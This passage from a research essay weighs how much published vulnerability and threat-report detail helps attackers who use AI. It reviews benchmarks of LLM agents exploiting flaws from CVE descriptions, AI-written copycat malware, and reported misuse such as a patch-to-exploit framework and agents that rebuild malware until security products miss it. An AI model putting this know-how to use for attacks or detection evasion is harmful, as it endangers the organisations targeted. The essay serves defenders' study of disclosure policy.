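The problem also exposes a limit of the Pyramid of Pain, which puts TTPs at the top. TTPs are a good way to recognise a group that isn't imitating another, but an imitator may easily copy habits that the original group would struggle to drop, especially from a written description. By contrast, the original group can change its file hashes in seconds, but an imitator who writes new code from a report can't reproduce them.

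Even without deliberate imitation, TTPs are a weak basis for identifying an attacker. Ferraz and colleagues cite work by A. Saha, Lindorfer and Caballero, who found that techniques alone rarely distinguish groups and that the software a group uses is often a better indicator. Barbieri and colleagues compared 172 groups by the software and vulnerabilities linked to them in MITRE's catalogue. About 9% had a near-identical match, mostly because the catalogue listed little or nothing for them. No group with at least two known programs had such a match.

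Software may not be a safe clue to who is behind an attack either, because the Trend Micro researchers were able to imitate it. Groups also share software without meaning to frame anyone. In the Earth Alux report, Trend Micro's analysts noted that other groups appeared to be using one of the loaders they described.

Flores and colleagues reply that copycat malware defeats only "a primitive view of attribution based solely on TTPs or IoCs" (indicators of compromise). They recommend the Diamond Model, in which investigators examine the adversary, its infrastructure, its capabilities and its victims together. McArdle told Williams that an investigator who can link all four is probably right, while one who only matches files will now "be wrong a lot more often". He said less mature security companies often do rely on what the malware looks like.

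The Diamond Model makes deception harder but not impossible. The Earth Alux report names the industries and countries the group has targeted, so an imitator could choose similar victims. Infrastructure is harder to fake because the imitator would need to use servers connected with the real group, though Flores and colleagues include that among the older tricks. They also suggest looking at the attackers' goal. A group that breaks in to steal money can copy a spy's tools more easily than it can hide its financial motive.

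Trend Micro's copy matched only what the company had published, so an investigator with samples of the original malware could also check for features that the report left out. Defenders who have only the public report can't do this, so they are the easiest to mislead.

For a company under attack, detecting the attack usually matters more than identifying the attacker. McArdle is fairly optimistic about detection. He told Williams that AI-written malware tends to repeat familiar behaviour even when the file looks new, so a rule that caught the last version might catch the next.

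The available tests are less encouraging. Wang and colleagues ran AURORA's attacks against three research systems that look for unusual behaviour, and the best of them detected about 48% of the malicious activity. The team had trained them on only five hours of normal computer use, which may have made the results worse. Saha and Shukla found that existing detection engines missed 46% of their 977 AI-written programs. But neither team tested McArdle's claim, because neither ran a detection rule written for a known piece of malware against an AI-written copy.

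## How much does the written detail itself add?

Trend Micro never tested its model without the Earth Alux report, so its experiment can't show how much the report added. Researchers who study software flaws have run that kind of comparison. They can easily test a model with and without a CVE entry, and they can tell fairly clearly on a test machine whether the attack worked.

### GPT-4 with and without a CVE entry

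In a much-cited comparison from April 2024, *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities*, Fang, Bindu and colleagues set an agent to attack copies of 15 known vulnerabilities in open-source software. An agent is a language model that can use tools, look at the result and choose its next step. This one ran on GPT-4 and had a web browser, a search engine and a terminal. It exploited 13 of the 15 flaws (87%) when given their CVE descriptions, but only one (7%) without them. Nine other models exploited none, even with the descriptions.

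The 87% is generous in one way, because it counts every flaw for which any of five attempts worked. A single attempt with the description worked 40% of the time.

Fifteen flaws is also a small sample. If they were chosen at random, the true success rates could plausibly lie between 62% and 96% with the description and between 1% and 30% without it. Those ranges don't overlap, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance. But the sample wasn't random, because Fang and colleagues left out flaws they could not reproduce, including some whose CVE entries were too vague. The remaining entries were complete enough to work from, which probably raised the 87% success rate with the description.

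GPT-4's training data explains little of the agent's success. It might have covered some of the 15 flaws, but 11 became public after the data ended, and the agent exploited nine of those. Web search is harder to rule out, because an agent given a flaw's description can use it to find advisories, blog posts and perhaps exploit code. The results "with the description" may therefore reflect everything the description helped the agent find, as well as the description itself.

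Removing the description also changed the task, because the agent now had to find a flaw before exploiting it. It identified the right flaw in five cases but exploited only one of the five, so finding the flaw was not the only difficulty. The agent took about as many steps as before, and Fang and colleagues suspect that it was running out of working memory.

A short description of the flaw raised GPT-4's success rate by 80 percentage points. The experiment didn't test a vaguer description or a long technical report, and this result covers only one 2024 model. It therefore can't show what an author would achieve by cutting three paragraphs from a detailed write-up.

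### Larger samples, and where the attempts failed

Later researchers tried many more flaws, mostly to build collections of working examples for security research. Most of their systems also had to install the vulnerable software, which was a large part of the work.

*From CVE Entries to Verifiable Exploits* (Ullah, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2025) describes a system called CVE-GENIE. It starts from a CVE entry and collects the source code, the patch and any advisory or proof of concept that the entry links to. Separate agents then install the vulnerable version of the software, write an exploit and write a program that checks whether the exploit worked. The researchers gave the system up to three tries at each of 841 flaws from June 2024 to May 2025, which were too recent for its models to have seen in training. It reproduced 428 of them, or 51%, at an average cost of $2.77 per flaw.

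Many of the failures had little to do with understanding the flaw. In 198 cases the system hit its limit of $5 or 45 minutes, and about two-fifths of the attempts that ran out of money were still at the installation stage. The agents never managed to install Discourse, a program for running web forums, because the instructions were on an outside page they could not open.

Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Agents for Automated Web Vulnerability Reproduction*, had worse results on 80 flaws in web software. They tested three agents with three models each and gave them the source code and the CVE description. The best combination reproduced 22.5% of the flaws within three tries. It reproduced 63% of one kind of flaw in JavaScript libraries, which are easy to install, but none of the SQL injection flaws, which let an attacker run his own commands on a website's database.

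In a separate test, even when the researchers told the agents the exact file and line of each flaw, the best combination triggered only 21.3% of the flaws. Login details helped far more. On 12 SQL injection flaws, the best combination triggered eight when the researchers gave it a valid login token, six when it had to log in by itself and one when it had no login information. The researchers had barred the agents from using a browser, which made logging in harder than it would be for a person.

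*A Dual-Loop Agent Framework for Automated Vulnerability Reproduction* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes Cve2PoC, a later system from the same group that also works from the CVE description and the target's code. When an attempt fails, Cve2PoC checks whether the plan for the attack was wrong or only the code, and returns to that step. It reproduced 82.9% of 387 flaws in npm packages (shared JavaScript code) and 54.3% of 230 flaws in Go, JavaScript and Python projects. It beat the best competing system by 11.3% on the first set and 20.4% on the second. Some earlier failures that seemed to be caused by thin descriptions were therefore caused by the agents.

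The system in *FORGE* (Shaikh, 2026) usually writes a small application around the vulnerable package and attacks that instead of installing the original product. FORGE at least triggered 409 of 603 flaws from CVE-GENIE's collection, or 67.8%. It failed to get an application running for 179 flaws, and got one running but failed to trigger the flaw in only 15 cases.

This was an easier test than a real attack. FORGE designs its applications so that an exploit has something to reach, and Shaikh left out memory errors in C and C++ programs. The system also read patches and databases of known exploits, so its score doesn't measure what a model can do with a description alone. Neither does the result in *Automated Vulnerability Validation and Verification*, where Lotfi, Katsis and Bertino (2025) reproduced 71 of 102 flaws, including some with no public proof of concept, because their system also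 looked up the blogs and advisories that the CVE entries linked to.

These success rates can't be ranked because each team chose different flaws and counted success differently. Some understate how often an attacker would succeed, because the victim has already installed the software and an attacker with a valuable target won't give up after spending $5. Others overstate it, because nobody was trying to stop the agents.

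### Taking details away one at a time

To find out which information mattered, Ullah and colleagues took 15 flaws that CVE-GENIE had reliably reproduced from the full record and reran it with parts of the record removed. It reproduced 11 without the advisory and proof of concept, and 10 without the patch. With only the CVE description, it still reproduced 9.

The researchers had picked these flaws because the system succeeded on them every time, so the score could only fall. The differences between 9, 10 and 11 are too small to mean much. A description of a sentence or two was enough for most of these flaws. Adding either the patch or the proof of concept made little difference, but adding both raised the score to 15.

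The runs without an advisory failed mainly because the system had trouble setting up the software or checking the result. Advisories often list the versions and settings to use. A defender who wants to test a fix needs that information, but an attacker sometimes doesn't, because the target is already running the software.

Another flaw that the researchers studied closely shows why removing a proof of concept may achieve little. The CVE entry was a single sentence that named a function and the kind of input that crashed it. When CVE-GENIE had the patch but no advisory, it found a test that the developer had added to make sure the bug didn't return, and this test closely resembled the proof of concept that the researchers had removed. The run took nine minutes and cost $0.67. With only the CVE entry, the system needed two runs, which took 20 minutes and cost $4.50, several times more but still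 cheap.

The full set of 841 flaws allows a rougher comparison, since about half had no proof of concept. For the 25 most common types of flaw, the system reproduced 56% of flaws with a proof of concept and 43% of those without, though some flaws may be counted twice. The difference varied widely by type. For flaws that expose private information, the rates were 75% and 22%, while for cross-site scripting, where an attacker plants code in a web page, both were 46%. Ullah and colleagues also state that 231 of the 428 successes had no proof of concept, which is hard to reconcile with those figures. People may also publish proofs of concept more often for flaws that are easy to exploit, which would make the proofs look more useful than they are.

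*BountyBench* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) tested eight agents on 40 flaws for which companies had paid rewards of $10 to $30,485, and varied how much information the agents received. With only the code and a running copy of the software, the agents succeeded on between 0% and 12.5% of the tasks. With the full bug report, they succeeded on between 32.5% and 67.5%. Part of the increase came from other help, because the agents with the full report also got a program that checked their work and any account details or identifiers they needed.

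In an intermediate condition, Zhang and colleagues told the agents only which category of weakness to look for, from a standard list with fewer than 1,000 entries. The total value of the flaws they found rose from $9,700 to $18,705, though a few expensive flaws could account for much of that rise. Such a hint contains about as much information as the answers to ten yes-or-no questions, and an attacker without it can try the likely categories one after another. The hint saves the attacker money, but an attacker doesn't need a report to get it.

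*CyberGym* (2025), a much larger test, contains 1,507 flaws in open-source C and C++ programs. The agent has to produce an input that crashes the old version of a program but not the repaired one. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 succeeded on 3.5% of the flaws when it had only the code, and on 9.4% when it also had a description of the flaw. A crash report and the patch raised its success further.

| Test | Information given | Success |
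|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, 15 flaws (Fang and colleagues) | No description | 7% |
| | CVE description, web search | 87% |
| GPT-4.1, 1,507 flaws (*CyberGym*) | Code | 3.5% |
| | Code and description | 9.4% |
| Eight agents, 40 flaws (Zhang and colleagues) | Code and running software | 0–12.5% |
| | The same, full bug report and checking program | 32.5–67.5% |
| CVE-GENIE, 15 flaws (Ullah and colleagues) | Code and description | 60% |
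| | Code, description, advisory and proof of concept | 67% |
| | Code, description and patch | 73% |
| | All of these | 100% |

In every test, more information led to more success. The largest relative increase came from having any description at all. The description is also the hardest part for an author to leave out, because administrators need to know which product to fix and why.

### Twenty-four words, and a rumour

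The median flaw description in *CyberGym* is 24 words long. In 2025, that was seldom enough for models to succeed. The best model in the main comparison, Claude Sonnet 4, succeeded on 17.9% of the flaws.

By November 2026 the short description was usually enough. *On the Reliability of CyberGym Evaluation* (Ding and Wu, 2026) examined a complete run by GLM-5.3, a 2026 model, with the same code and the same short descriptions. The model scored 85.3%, but Ding and Wu found that in 89 cases the crash apparently came from a different flaw than the one described. When they counted only crashes from the described flaw and left out ten cases with too little evidence, the score fell to 78.8%.

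An input that crashes a program is not yet a tool for breaking into it, so this result doesn't mean that GLM-5.3 could turn four out of five descriptions into an attack. The benchmark's flaws also date from 2017 to April 2025, and GLM-5.3 is a 2026 model, so its training data may have included information about many of them. The benchmark's creators found no significant difference between older and newer flaws when they tested four 2025 models, but they did not test GLM-5.3.

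Anil Madhavapeddy, a Cambridge computer scientist who helps maintain the programming language OCaml, thinks even 24 words may be more than an attacker needs. Willison (2026) quotes his August 2026 account in *Just a rumour of a bug is enough to find a security*. Developers of an OCaml project had shared a patch for discussion. Normally, days pass before anyone tries to use the flaw. "Within about ten minutes", Madhavapeddy writes, his website was receiving requests designed to exploit path traversal, a kind of flaw that lets outsiders read files they shouldn't see. He took this as a sign that automated programs were watching public code. He also reports that his own agents could find a new flaw when given a slight hint.

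The ten minutes are weaker evidence than they sound. Automated scanners send path-traversal requests to websites all the time, whether or not anyone has just published a patch. If a site got ten such requests an hour at random moments, for example, the chance of at least one in any given ten minutes would be about 81%. At one request an hour, it would be about 15%. Madhavapeddy's account gives no figure for normal traffic and no comparison with a similar site unconnected to the patch. Even if somebody was reacting to the patch, the request was only an attempt, and that person had the changed code to read, which is much more than a rumour.

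His experiment with his own agents is more relevant, but it needs a control too. Someone would have to run the same agents with no hint and with a false one. If they found real flaws just as often after a false hint, the useful part of the hint was the encouragement to look. According to InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026), he argues that agents can turn public clues into working exploits. That is plausible given GLM-5.3's score, but one maintainer's experience can't show how often it happens.

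A second example is a leak in October 2026. Calif, a security firm that had helped report flaws in the programming language PHP, mistakenly published a video before the details were due to be released. The video showed the firm's exploit working and revealed limited details. Copies circulated after the firm deleted it, and according to an account Willison quotes, the video helped others develop exploits faster. News of the flaws had already leaked by then, so it is hard to say how much the video added.

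### Do better models need the detail more, or less?

An attacker's model and a published report can be complements, where having more of one makes the other more useful (as with cars and petrol), or substitutes, where it makes the other less useful (as with two maps of the same town). Which they are seems to depend on how good the model is.

In Fang and colleagues' 2024 experiment, written detail helped only the most capable model. A CVE description raised GPT-4's success rate by 80 percentage points, while nine weaker models failed even with one. The results from 2025 look similar. Zhang and colleagues ran five models in the same basic agent. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored highest both without a report (5%) and with one (67.5%), and it also gained the most. The others gained between 35 and 55 points. These figures are rough because the test covered only 40 flaws, but they give no sign that better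 models needed the report less.

More recent models can find serious flaws without a written description. Researchers at the security company Wiz discovered the first of the PHP flaws on 19 August 2026 using Gemini 4 Argon, GPT-5.6 Sol and a tool of their own, according to a timeline that Willison reproduces. A day later they had confirmed that an attacker could use it to run code on websites built with Drupal, a popular publishing system, without logging in. The researchers were expert users, and the timeline doesn't show how many searches found nothing. But they found the flaw two months before the leak, when they had no report to work from.

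Maintainers of open-source software are seeing the same change in the reports they receive. Nick Craig-Wood, who maintains the file-copying program rclone, received about 20 reports of security flaws in its first ten years and more than 40 in a single month of 2026. According to Willison, about three-quarters contained something that needed attention. Craig-Wood attributes the increase to AI. Some people may not have used AI to find the flaws they reported, but an increase this large suggests that finding flaws has become much easier.

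Nobody has measured whether the gap between scores with and without a description has narrowed. Ding and Wu tested GLM-5.3 only with descriptions. If it would score 20% with the code alone, a description would add about 65 points, far more than the 6 it added for GPT-4.1. If it would score 75%, a description would add about 10. Either is possible on the published evidence. Future change in the gap is easier to predict, because GLM-5.3 already scores 85% with a description and can gain at most 15 more points. If its score without one rises by more than that, the gap must narrow.

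The benchmark also makes descriptions look more valuable than they are to some attackers. An agent with only the code scores nothing for finding a serious flaw if the repaired version still contains it, but a criminal who wants to get into a company doesn't care which flaw he uses. He may care a great deal about how long the search takes, though, and a description that cuts it from a week to an hour is useful even if his model would have found the flaw eventually.

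The relevant question for an author is how much one detail raises an attacker's chance of success. For known flaws in open-source software, most technical details now seem to add little to that chance once the description and the patch are public. Leaving out the proof of concept still makes an attack slower and more expensive, mainly for people with weak models or little money.

Results could differ for other kinds of report. The tests since 2025 let the agents study source code, or at least the vulnerable package. An attacker who wants to break into SonicWall's equipment has only the finished product, so a good description of the flaw may save much more work. A threat report also mostly describes what an attacker did, which a model can't learn from the victim's code. The only comparison for threat reports is by Wang and colleagues, who measured how closely an attack resembled the report,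 not whether it succeeded.

The login test by Liu and colleagues suggests that details no model can deduce will keep their value longest. A valid login token is one such detail, and when the same agent got one, it went from one success in 12 to eight. Incident reports sometimes contain facts about a real victim that an outsider would struggle to work out, such as account names, internal addresses or the layout of a network. Most readers who want to protect a different network don't need these facts.

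## Do real attackers use published reports this way?

Some attackers use published security information in a similar way. In 2026, Google described a North Korean group that used a language model to process public records of software flaws in bulk, and an unidentified attacker whose software turned patches into attacks without a human operator. Both were looking for flaws to exploit. Google doesn't describe either of them giving a model a threat report and asking it to produce the malware described there, as Trend Micro's researchers did with a report on Earth Alux.

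To show that a publication led to an attack, investigators would have to see the text go into a model, working code come out, and somebody use that code on a victim. An AI company can see the first two steps in its own records but usually loses track of the code after that. Incident responders see the attack but have to guess how the attacker prepared it. Most published cases therefore lack evidence either of how the code was produced or of its use on a victim.

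### Attackers who gave a model public records

APT45, a North Korean state-backed group, is the clearest case. Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (May 2026) describes the group sending thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse different CVEs and check proof-of-concept exploits. Google thinks this gave APT45 a stock of exploits that it could hardly have managed without AI.

In 2021 Conti's boss had to ask around for someone who could do this kind of work on a single SonicWall flaw. A state-backed group probably has such people already, so AI would mainly let it study more flaws. A team that can study, say, 20 flaws a month has to pick the most promising. If a model can look at 2,000, the team can also try the less promising ones, including old flaws that some victims never fixed.

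Because APT45 was checking proofs of concept, part of its work was testing code that already existed, which is easier than building an attack from a description. Google doesn't say how many of the exploits worked or whether the group used any of them on a victim. We also can't tell from the prompts how far APT45 would have got with only the vulnerable software and no CVE entry.

Google's other case involves much older publications. WooYun was a Chinese platform that collected reports of security flaws from outside researchers. Somebody has condensed more than 85,000 of its cases, dating from 2010 to 2016, into an add-on for Claude's coding tool. Google saw attackers experimenting with the add-on.

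The add-on's old cases serve as worked examples rather than as a specification, since few attackers in 2026 are likely to want to break into a website through a hole reported in 2013. The examples are supposed to make the model read new code more like an experienced tester and notice logic errors it would otherwise miss. This is plausible, because models can pick up a pattern from examples without further training. But Google doesn't compare the model with and without the archive, or name any flaw that an attacker found with its help.

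Redaction does little against this use. An author deciding whether to redact a paragraph asks whether it would help with a particular attack. Removing any one case from the archive would matter little, since 84,999 others would remain, and together they may teach a model something. The people who reported those flaws could not have expected this use, and nobody can withdraw the reports now. Defenders can use the same archive to check their own code.

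Attackers were using models to read about known flaws well before 2026, though on a smaller scale. In February 2024, Microsoft and OpenAI reported that Emerald Sleet, another North Korean group, had used OpenAI's models to understand publicly known vulnerabilities, including a Windows flaw called Follina. This is direct evidence of an attacker using a model to study published information, but asking a chatbot to explain a flaw is much like looking it up with a search engine. In May 2026, Google found that attackers still mostly used models as everyone else does, for research and troubleshooting.

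Google also saw attackers set up deliberately vulnerable test systems and run AI agents on them, apparently to make AI-written exploits more reliable before using them. Attackers who make their mistakes on test systems, as Choi and colleagues' system did in its laboratory, are less likely to set off an alarm later, at least if the test systems resemble the victim's.

### A program that reads patches

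The February edition of Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), which covered the last quarter of 2025, reported that AI helped attackers do research and write deceptive messages and malware faster. By the November edition (2026), Google had found an attacker who had automated the process of turning patches into attacks.

SiliconANGLE's *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits* (2026) describes the framework, called exploit_agent, which was on a server that its owner had left exposed to the internet. It used several language models, some commercial and others running on the attacker's own machines. Each time the makers of a popular web application announced a patch, the framework compared the code before and after the patch, looked for the flaw that had been fixed, drafted an exploit and ran it.

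The server also held data stolen from victims. The attacker seemed most interested in French websites in media, entertainment and education, and had left a comment in Russian in one of the files. Because the server held both the AI system and the stolen data, this case comes closer than most to showing the whole path from publication to victim. But the server also held scripts for guessing passwords, and the attacker may have used those to steal some or all of the data. SiliconANGLE doesn't report how many of the AI-written exploits worked.

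Written advice played a small part here. The framework used the announcement to determine when to look and the code to locate the flaw. If a software maker had cut its patch note to one line, the framework could still have compared the same two versions. Google suggests that attackers may find this more efficient than hunting for zero-days because the material on a patched flaw is finite. A model only has to examine the parts of a program that changed.

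SiliconANGLE presents the discovery as a reversal, because two months earlier Google had reported seeing no fully autonomous attack systems in use against real targets. SecurityBrief Asia describes that statement more narrowly, as covering only systems that exploit zero-days. If that is right, the November finding doesn't contradict it, because exploit_agent worked on flaws that already had a patch. *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (Markovic, 2026) also describes the framework as exploiting patched flaws without human input.

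Defenders publish attack software as well as text, and attackers use the software. Several open-source frameworks let AI agents carry out a penetration test, an authorised attempt to break into a system to find its weak points. SiliconANGLE reports that an intruder used one of these frameworks inside an American aerospace organisation, and that somebody else used a modified one to scan a wide range of organisations in Asia between late August and early October 2026. In May, Google described a suspected Chinese group using two such tools against a Japanese technology firm and an East Asian security company. Anthropic reported that the attackers in a 2025 Chinese espionage campaign, in which Claude did most of the work, also relied mainly on open-source security tools.

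These cases are better documented than the use of threat reports, partly because a known program, unlike a paragraph of text, leaves recognisable traces. According to SiliconANGLE, the current frameworks also leave so many traces when run without restrictions that defenders can detect them more easily.

### Attacks within days of disclosure

Sometimes the main clue that attackers used a disclosure is that they struck soon after it, apparently with AI's help. In late August 2026, attackers exploited two zero-day flaws together in PaperCut, a program that manages office printers. Within a day of the flaws' disclosure, security researchers had used language models to build working exploits. Four days after the disclosure, a much larger campaign began, and the security firm GreyNoise believes the attacker relied on models to build the exploits.

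The Hacker News' *PaperCut Attacker Uses Hundreds of AI Agents to Compromise 440+ Instances* (2026) attributes the campaign to a suspected Russian speaker. *AI agents exploited PaperCut flaws to breach 395 organizations* (Markovic, 2026) reports that the 440 servers were in 48 countries and that the agents broke into some of them in under 30 seconds. SiliconANGLE adds that the attacker gained control of one victim's whole network within minutes of getting in.

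These accounts don't show what material the models had. By the fourth day the attacker might have had the advisory, the patch, somebody else's exploit or traces of the first attacks. The people who exploited the flaws in August needed none of that published material. AI may also have contributed more to the size of the campaign than to the exploit. Breaking into 440 servers means repeating and adjusting the same work hundreds of times, and a criminal could write the exploit himself and leave that repetition to agents.

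A similar attack hit WordPress, the website software, in July 2026. *Hackers are mass-exploiting two WordPress vulnerabilities* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AI helped find the weakness and build an attack that used it, and that millions of sites may have been exposed. WordPress is open source, so anyone could compare the patched code with the old version, regardless of what the advisory left out.

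Speed alone is poor evidence that attackers used AI, because even before language models, skilled people could reverse-engineer some patches within days. In February 2026, US officials warned of attacks on a flaw that an autonomous research agent from Hacktron AI had found in BeyondTrust's software. In a news article for The Record, Greig (2026) reports that one group of attackers was exploiting the flaw within four days of disclosure, and five more had joined by the seventh day. AI helped find the flaw, but nothing in Greig's account shows that any of the six groups used AI.

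### What the code reveals about its origin

Malware written by a model often shows signs of it. Early in 2026 the security company Darktrace used a decoy server to catch malware that exploited React2Shell, a flaw in the web software React that had become public in December 2025. The code had signs of a language model's writing, but they aren't evidence of what the model had read. The attacker could have supplied the advisory, the patch or a public exploit, or just named the flaw and let the model search, and the resulting code could be much the same.

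The same limit applies to the zero-day that Google described in May 2026. It was the first Google had found that it believed attackers had developed with AI. The flaw was in a popular open-source tool for managing computer systems, and it let an attacker who already had a valid password skip the second login check. A group of prominent criminals planned to use it against many victims at once. Google reported the flaw to the tool's maker and may have stopped the attack before it began.

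Google had high confidence that the criminals had used a model, though it didn't think the model was Gemini. The exploit was full of tutorial-style explanations, was laid out like a textbook example and contained an invented severity score. These features are good evidence that a model wrote the script, but weaker evidence that a model found the flaw, because a person could have found it and then asked for the code. Google's argument that AI helped find the flaw is based partly on what type of flaw it was. The developer had written in an exception that contradicted the rule about the second check, and Google says models are good at noticing such contradictions, while conventional scanners mostly look for crashes and unsafe handling of input.

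If Google is right, the criminals had the information a detailed advisory would contain before any advisory existed, though they did have public source code to study. Another group, which Google calls UNC2814, used Gemini to help look for flaws in TP-Link firmware, the software built into that company's devices. Google doesn't say whether the group found any.

The zero-day also makes it harder to treat publications and models as alternatives. No one had published an account of this flaw, but the model had presumably learned from many accounts of similar ones, and attackers were trying out the WooYun archive as a way to give models such accounts. Withholding one advisory could not have prevented the discovery. Nobody knows whether a model that had never seen any security writing could have found the flaw.

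### What AI companies don't see

Google based its May report on activity in Gemini, break-ins investigated by its subsidiary Mandiant, and its own research. When attackers use another company's model, Google has to rely on the traces they leave behind. SecurityBrief Asia notes that attackers also use open-weight models. Anyone can download these and run them privately, so no provider sees the prompts. A careful criminal who wanted to turn a threat report into malware would have good reason to use one.

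Even on a commercial service, such a request may be hard to recognise, because defenders also ask models to explain advisories and test proofs of concept. An attacker can paste in one paragraph of a report without its title, and the request will look like an ordinary programming question. APT45 stood out partly because it sent thousands of similar prompts, and an attacker who needed only ten would be less conspicuous.

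Companies also choose which cases to publish. Google doesn't say how many groups tried what APT45 did, or how often they failed. It sells security services as well as AI, and dramatic cases attract more attention than failed experiments, so its reports may make attackers look more advanced than they usually are. On the other hand, investigators found exploit_agent on a server its owner had left unprotected, and they are less likely to find the work of someone more careful. Outsiders can't tell which bias is larger, so the lack of a documented case of an attacker rebuilding malware from a threat report is only weak evidence that nobody has done it.

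### More exploited flaws, most of them already patched

Counts of exploited flaws avoid part of this problem because they don't depend on whose model the attackers used. Google's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026), published on 30 September, examined the first eight months of the year. *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw* (Woollacott, 2026) reports the monthly averages in the first two rows below. The third row is the difference between them.

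| Exploited flaws per month | 2025 | January–August 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 10.5 | 18 | +71% |
| Zero-days | 8 | 11 | +38% |
| Others (n-days) | 2.5 | 7 | +180% |

Zero-days were still the majority in 2026, but n-days accounted for 4.5 of the 7.5 additional flaws per month. One would expect this if attackers were using models on patches and advisories. Google's researchers, quoted by Greig, also attribute the increase to attackers quickly exploiting high-risk flaws rather than to a surge in new zero-days.

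The third row is approximate because it assumes that both averages come from the same set of flaws. It may also change, since Google warns that its zero-day totals shift as investigators discover past incidents. If they find that somebody attacked one of the 2026 n-days before its patch came out, that flaw becomes a zero-day. The total for those eight months will probably grow too, because attackers had had only a few weeks to exploit the flaws disclosed in August.

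A larger problem is that attackers had many more flaws to choose from. Greig reports that disclosures rose from 5,045 in January 2026 to 10,740 in August. If attackers exploit the same share of twice as many flaws, the number of exploited flaws doubles without the attackers becoming more capable. Submissions to the US government's vulnerability database had already risen by 263% between 2020 and 2025.

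The new flaws also seem to be more attractive to attackers. Woollacott reports that high-risk disclosures rose 167%, from 131 in January to 350 in August. Markovic (2026), in *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want*, reports that half of the flaws discovered with AI let an attacker run code on somebody else's machine. AI could therefore have caused much of the rise in exploitation by helping researchers find flaws that are more useful to attackers, even if no attacker used AI.

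These figures count flaws rather than attacks or victims, so the PaperCut campaign adds two to the total whether it hit one organisation or 395. Google also counted only flaws that were both disclosed and exploited within the period, which would exclude an old flaw that APT45 revived in 2026. The counts could therefore miss the kind of use for which there is the best direct evidence.

Most published flaws lead to no known attack. Greig cites a US government figure of more than 67,000 new CVEs in 2026 by late September. Google counted 141 exploited flaws up to the end of August, or roughly one for every 475 new CVEs. Some attacks go unnoticed, but the gap is so large that a shortage of descriptions can't be the usual obstacle for attackers. They also need a flaw worth exploiting in a product that enough interesting victims use.

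### Why the average time to exploit can be negative

Another common statistic is time-to-exploit, the number of days between the release of a patch and the first known attack. Mandiant put the average at 63 days for 2018 and 2019, and at five days for 2023. It has since fallen below zero, meaning that, on average, the first known attack now comes before the patch.

The average is negative when zero-days, which count as negative numbers, outweigh the rest. This can happen even if attackers get no faster at building exploits from advisories. Suppose that attackers exploit ten flaws in a year, eight of them 20 days after the patch and two of them 30 days before it. The average is 10 days. The next year they exploit ten flaws with the same timings, but five are zero-days. The average falls to minus 5 days, although attackers who waited for the patch took 20 days in both years.

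The average can even rise when attackers exploit more patched flaws. Suppose that in the second year attackers also use AI to exploit ten more flaws, each four days after its patch. That would be bad news for anyone who publishes advisories, but the average would rise from minus 5 to minus 0.5 days, as if defenders had gained time. To find out whether attackers are making faster use of publications, an analyst would have to track n-days separately from zero-days. The *SoK* survey found no noticeable shortening of the time from disclosure to attack.

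VulnCheck, a company that tracks exploited flaws, reports that about three in ten of the flaws it added to its list in 2025 had been exploited on or before the day their CVE entries were published. In these cases the entry can't have helped the first attacker, unless the attack came later that same day. It may have helped later attackers, who can be far more numerous, as the PaperCut campaign shows.

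Ransomware groups seem to rely even less on other people's publications. VulnCheck linked 39 flaws to ransomware attacks in 2025, and attackers had exploited more than half of them as zero-days. About a third still had no public or commercial exploit code in January 2026, which suggests that some groups write their own exploits and keep them private.

Better detection also makes attackers look faster. If more companies watch for attacks and share what they find, they will notice the first attack on a flaw sooner and add more flaws to the list. A fall from 20 days to five could partly mean that people used to miss the attacks on day five. Recent flaws have the opposite problem to old ones, because analysts can only have recorded the quick attacks on them so far.

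Dates also can't separate the effect of a written description from that of the patch, because software makers often release both on the same day. An attack four days later is equally consistent with a criminal who gave a model the advisory and one who, like the owner of exploit_agent, had it compare two versions of the code. In the passage that Greig quotes, Google's researchers say only that it is "possible" that attackers find it easier to use AI on published material than to discover new zero-days. The material they list includes differences between product versions, patches, proof-of-concept code and disclosure announcements, and only the announcements are mainly prose.

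## What do defenders lose when details are withheld?

An author who cuts a paragraph to slow attackers down also takes it away from defenders. How much defenders lose depends on their job. Someone deciding which patch to install needs much less detail than someone writing a rule to catch a new backdoor.

### What each job needs

| Defender's job | Detail it needs most | What remains without it |
|---|---|---|
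| Deciding which patches come first | Product, versions, severity, whether attacks have begun | Guesswork about which flaws matter |
| Searching for past break-ins | Indicators of compromise, dates | A slower search for anything unusual |
| Writing detection rules | Procedures, down to commands and file locations | Rules that miss the attack or flag harmless activity |
| Testing whether a fix works | A proof of concept, or enough detail to write one | The maker's word |
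| Checking a vendor's claims | Samples, indicators, an account of the method | The vendor's reputation |

Defenders need the least detail when deciding which patches to install first. Attackers exploit only a small share of published flaws, so an administrator with hundreds of updates waiting mainly wants to know which flaws attackers are already using. It also helps to know whether an attacker needs a password and whether the product is vulnerable only with an unusual setting. An author can state all of this without explaining how the exploit works.

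Defenders need indicators, such as file hashes, to search for past break-ins. These give a copycat little to build with, although the group itself can learn from them what investigators have found. AI is making some indicators go out of date faster. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a Russian espionage group whose AI agents checked whether security products recognised its malware and, if so, rebuilt it until they no longer did. A file hash does little to block such an attacker, but it still matches the old file, so it can reveal a break-in that a victim missed if the group used the same file on more than one victim.

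To write detection rules, defenders need the level of detail that report authors worry most about publishing. *CTI-REALM* (Chakraborty, Ho and colleagues, 2026), a Microsoft test of AI agents that write such rules, gives the example of an attacker who uses a Linux machine's scheduler to run a command later. MITRE's catalogue lists this technique as "Scheduled Task/Job". An analyst who knew only that name would have to look at every scheduled job in the company, most of which are harmless. The correct rule looks for one particular program together with a pattern in the command line. Choi and colleagues' system used the same kinds of detail to rebuild attacks from Korean reports.

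Defenders don't need every low-level detail. Someone watching network traffic needs to know what the malware's messages look like, but rarely needs the code that generates them.

To test a fix, an administrator runs the same attack before and after the update. If the author has left out the proof of concept, a model may be able to write a replacement cheaply, as Ullah and colleagues' system did. But if the replacement is faulty and the attack fails, a defender may wrongly conclude that the fix works, whereas an attacker tries again. Even a good proof of concept tests only one way in, and Heldt and colleagues' tests showed that a repair can leave others open.

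### A report without indicators

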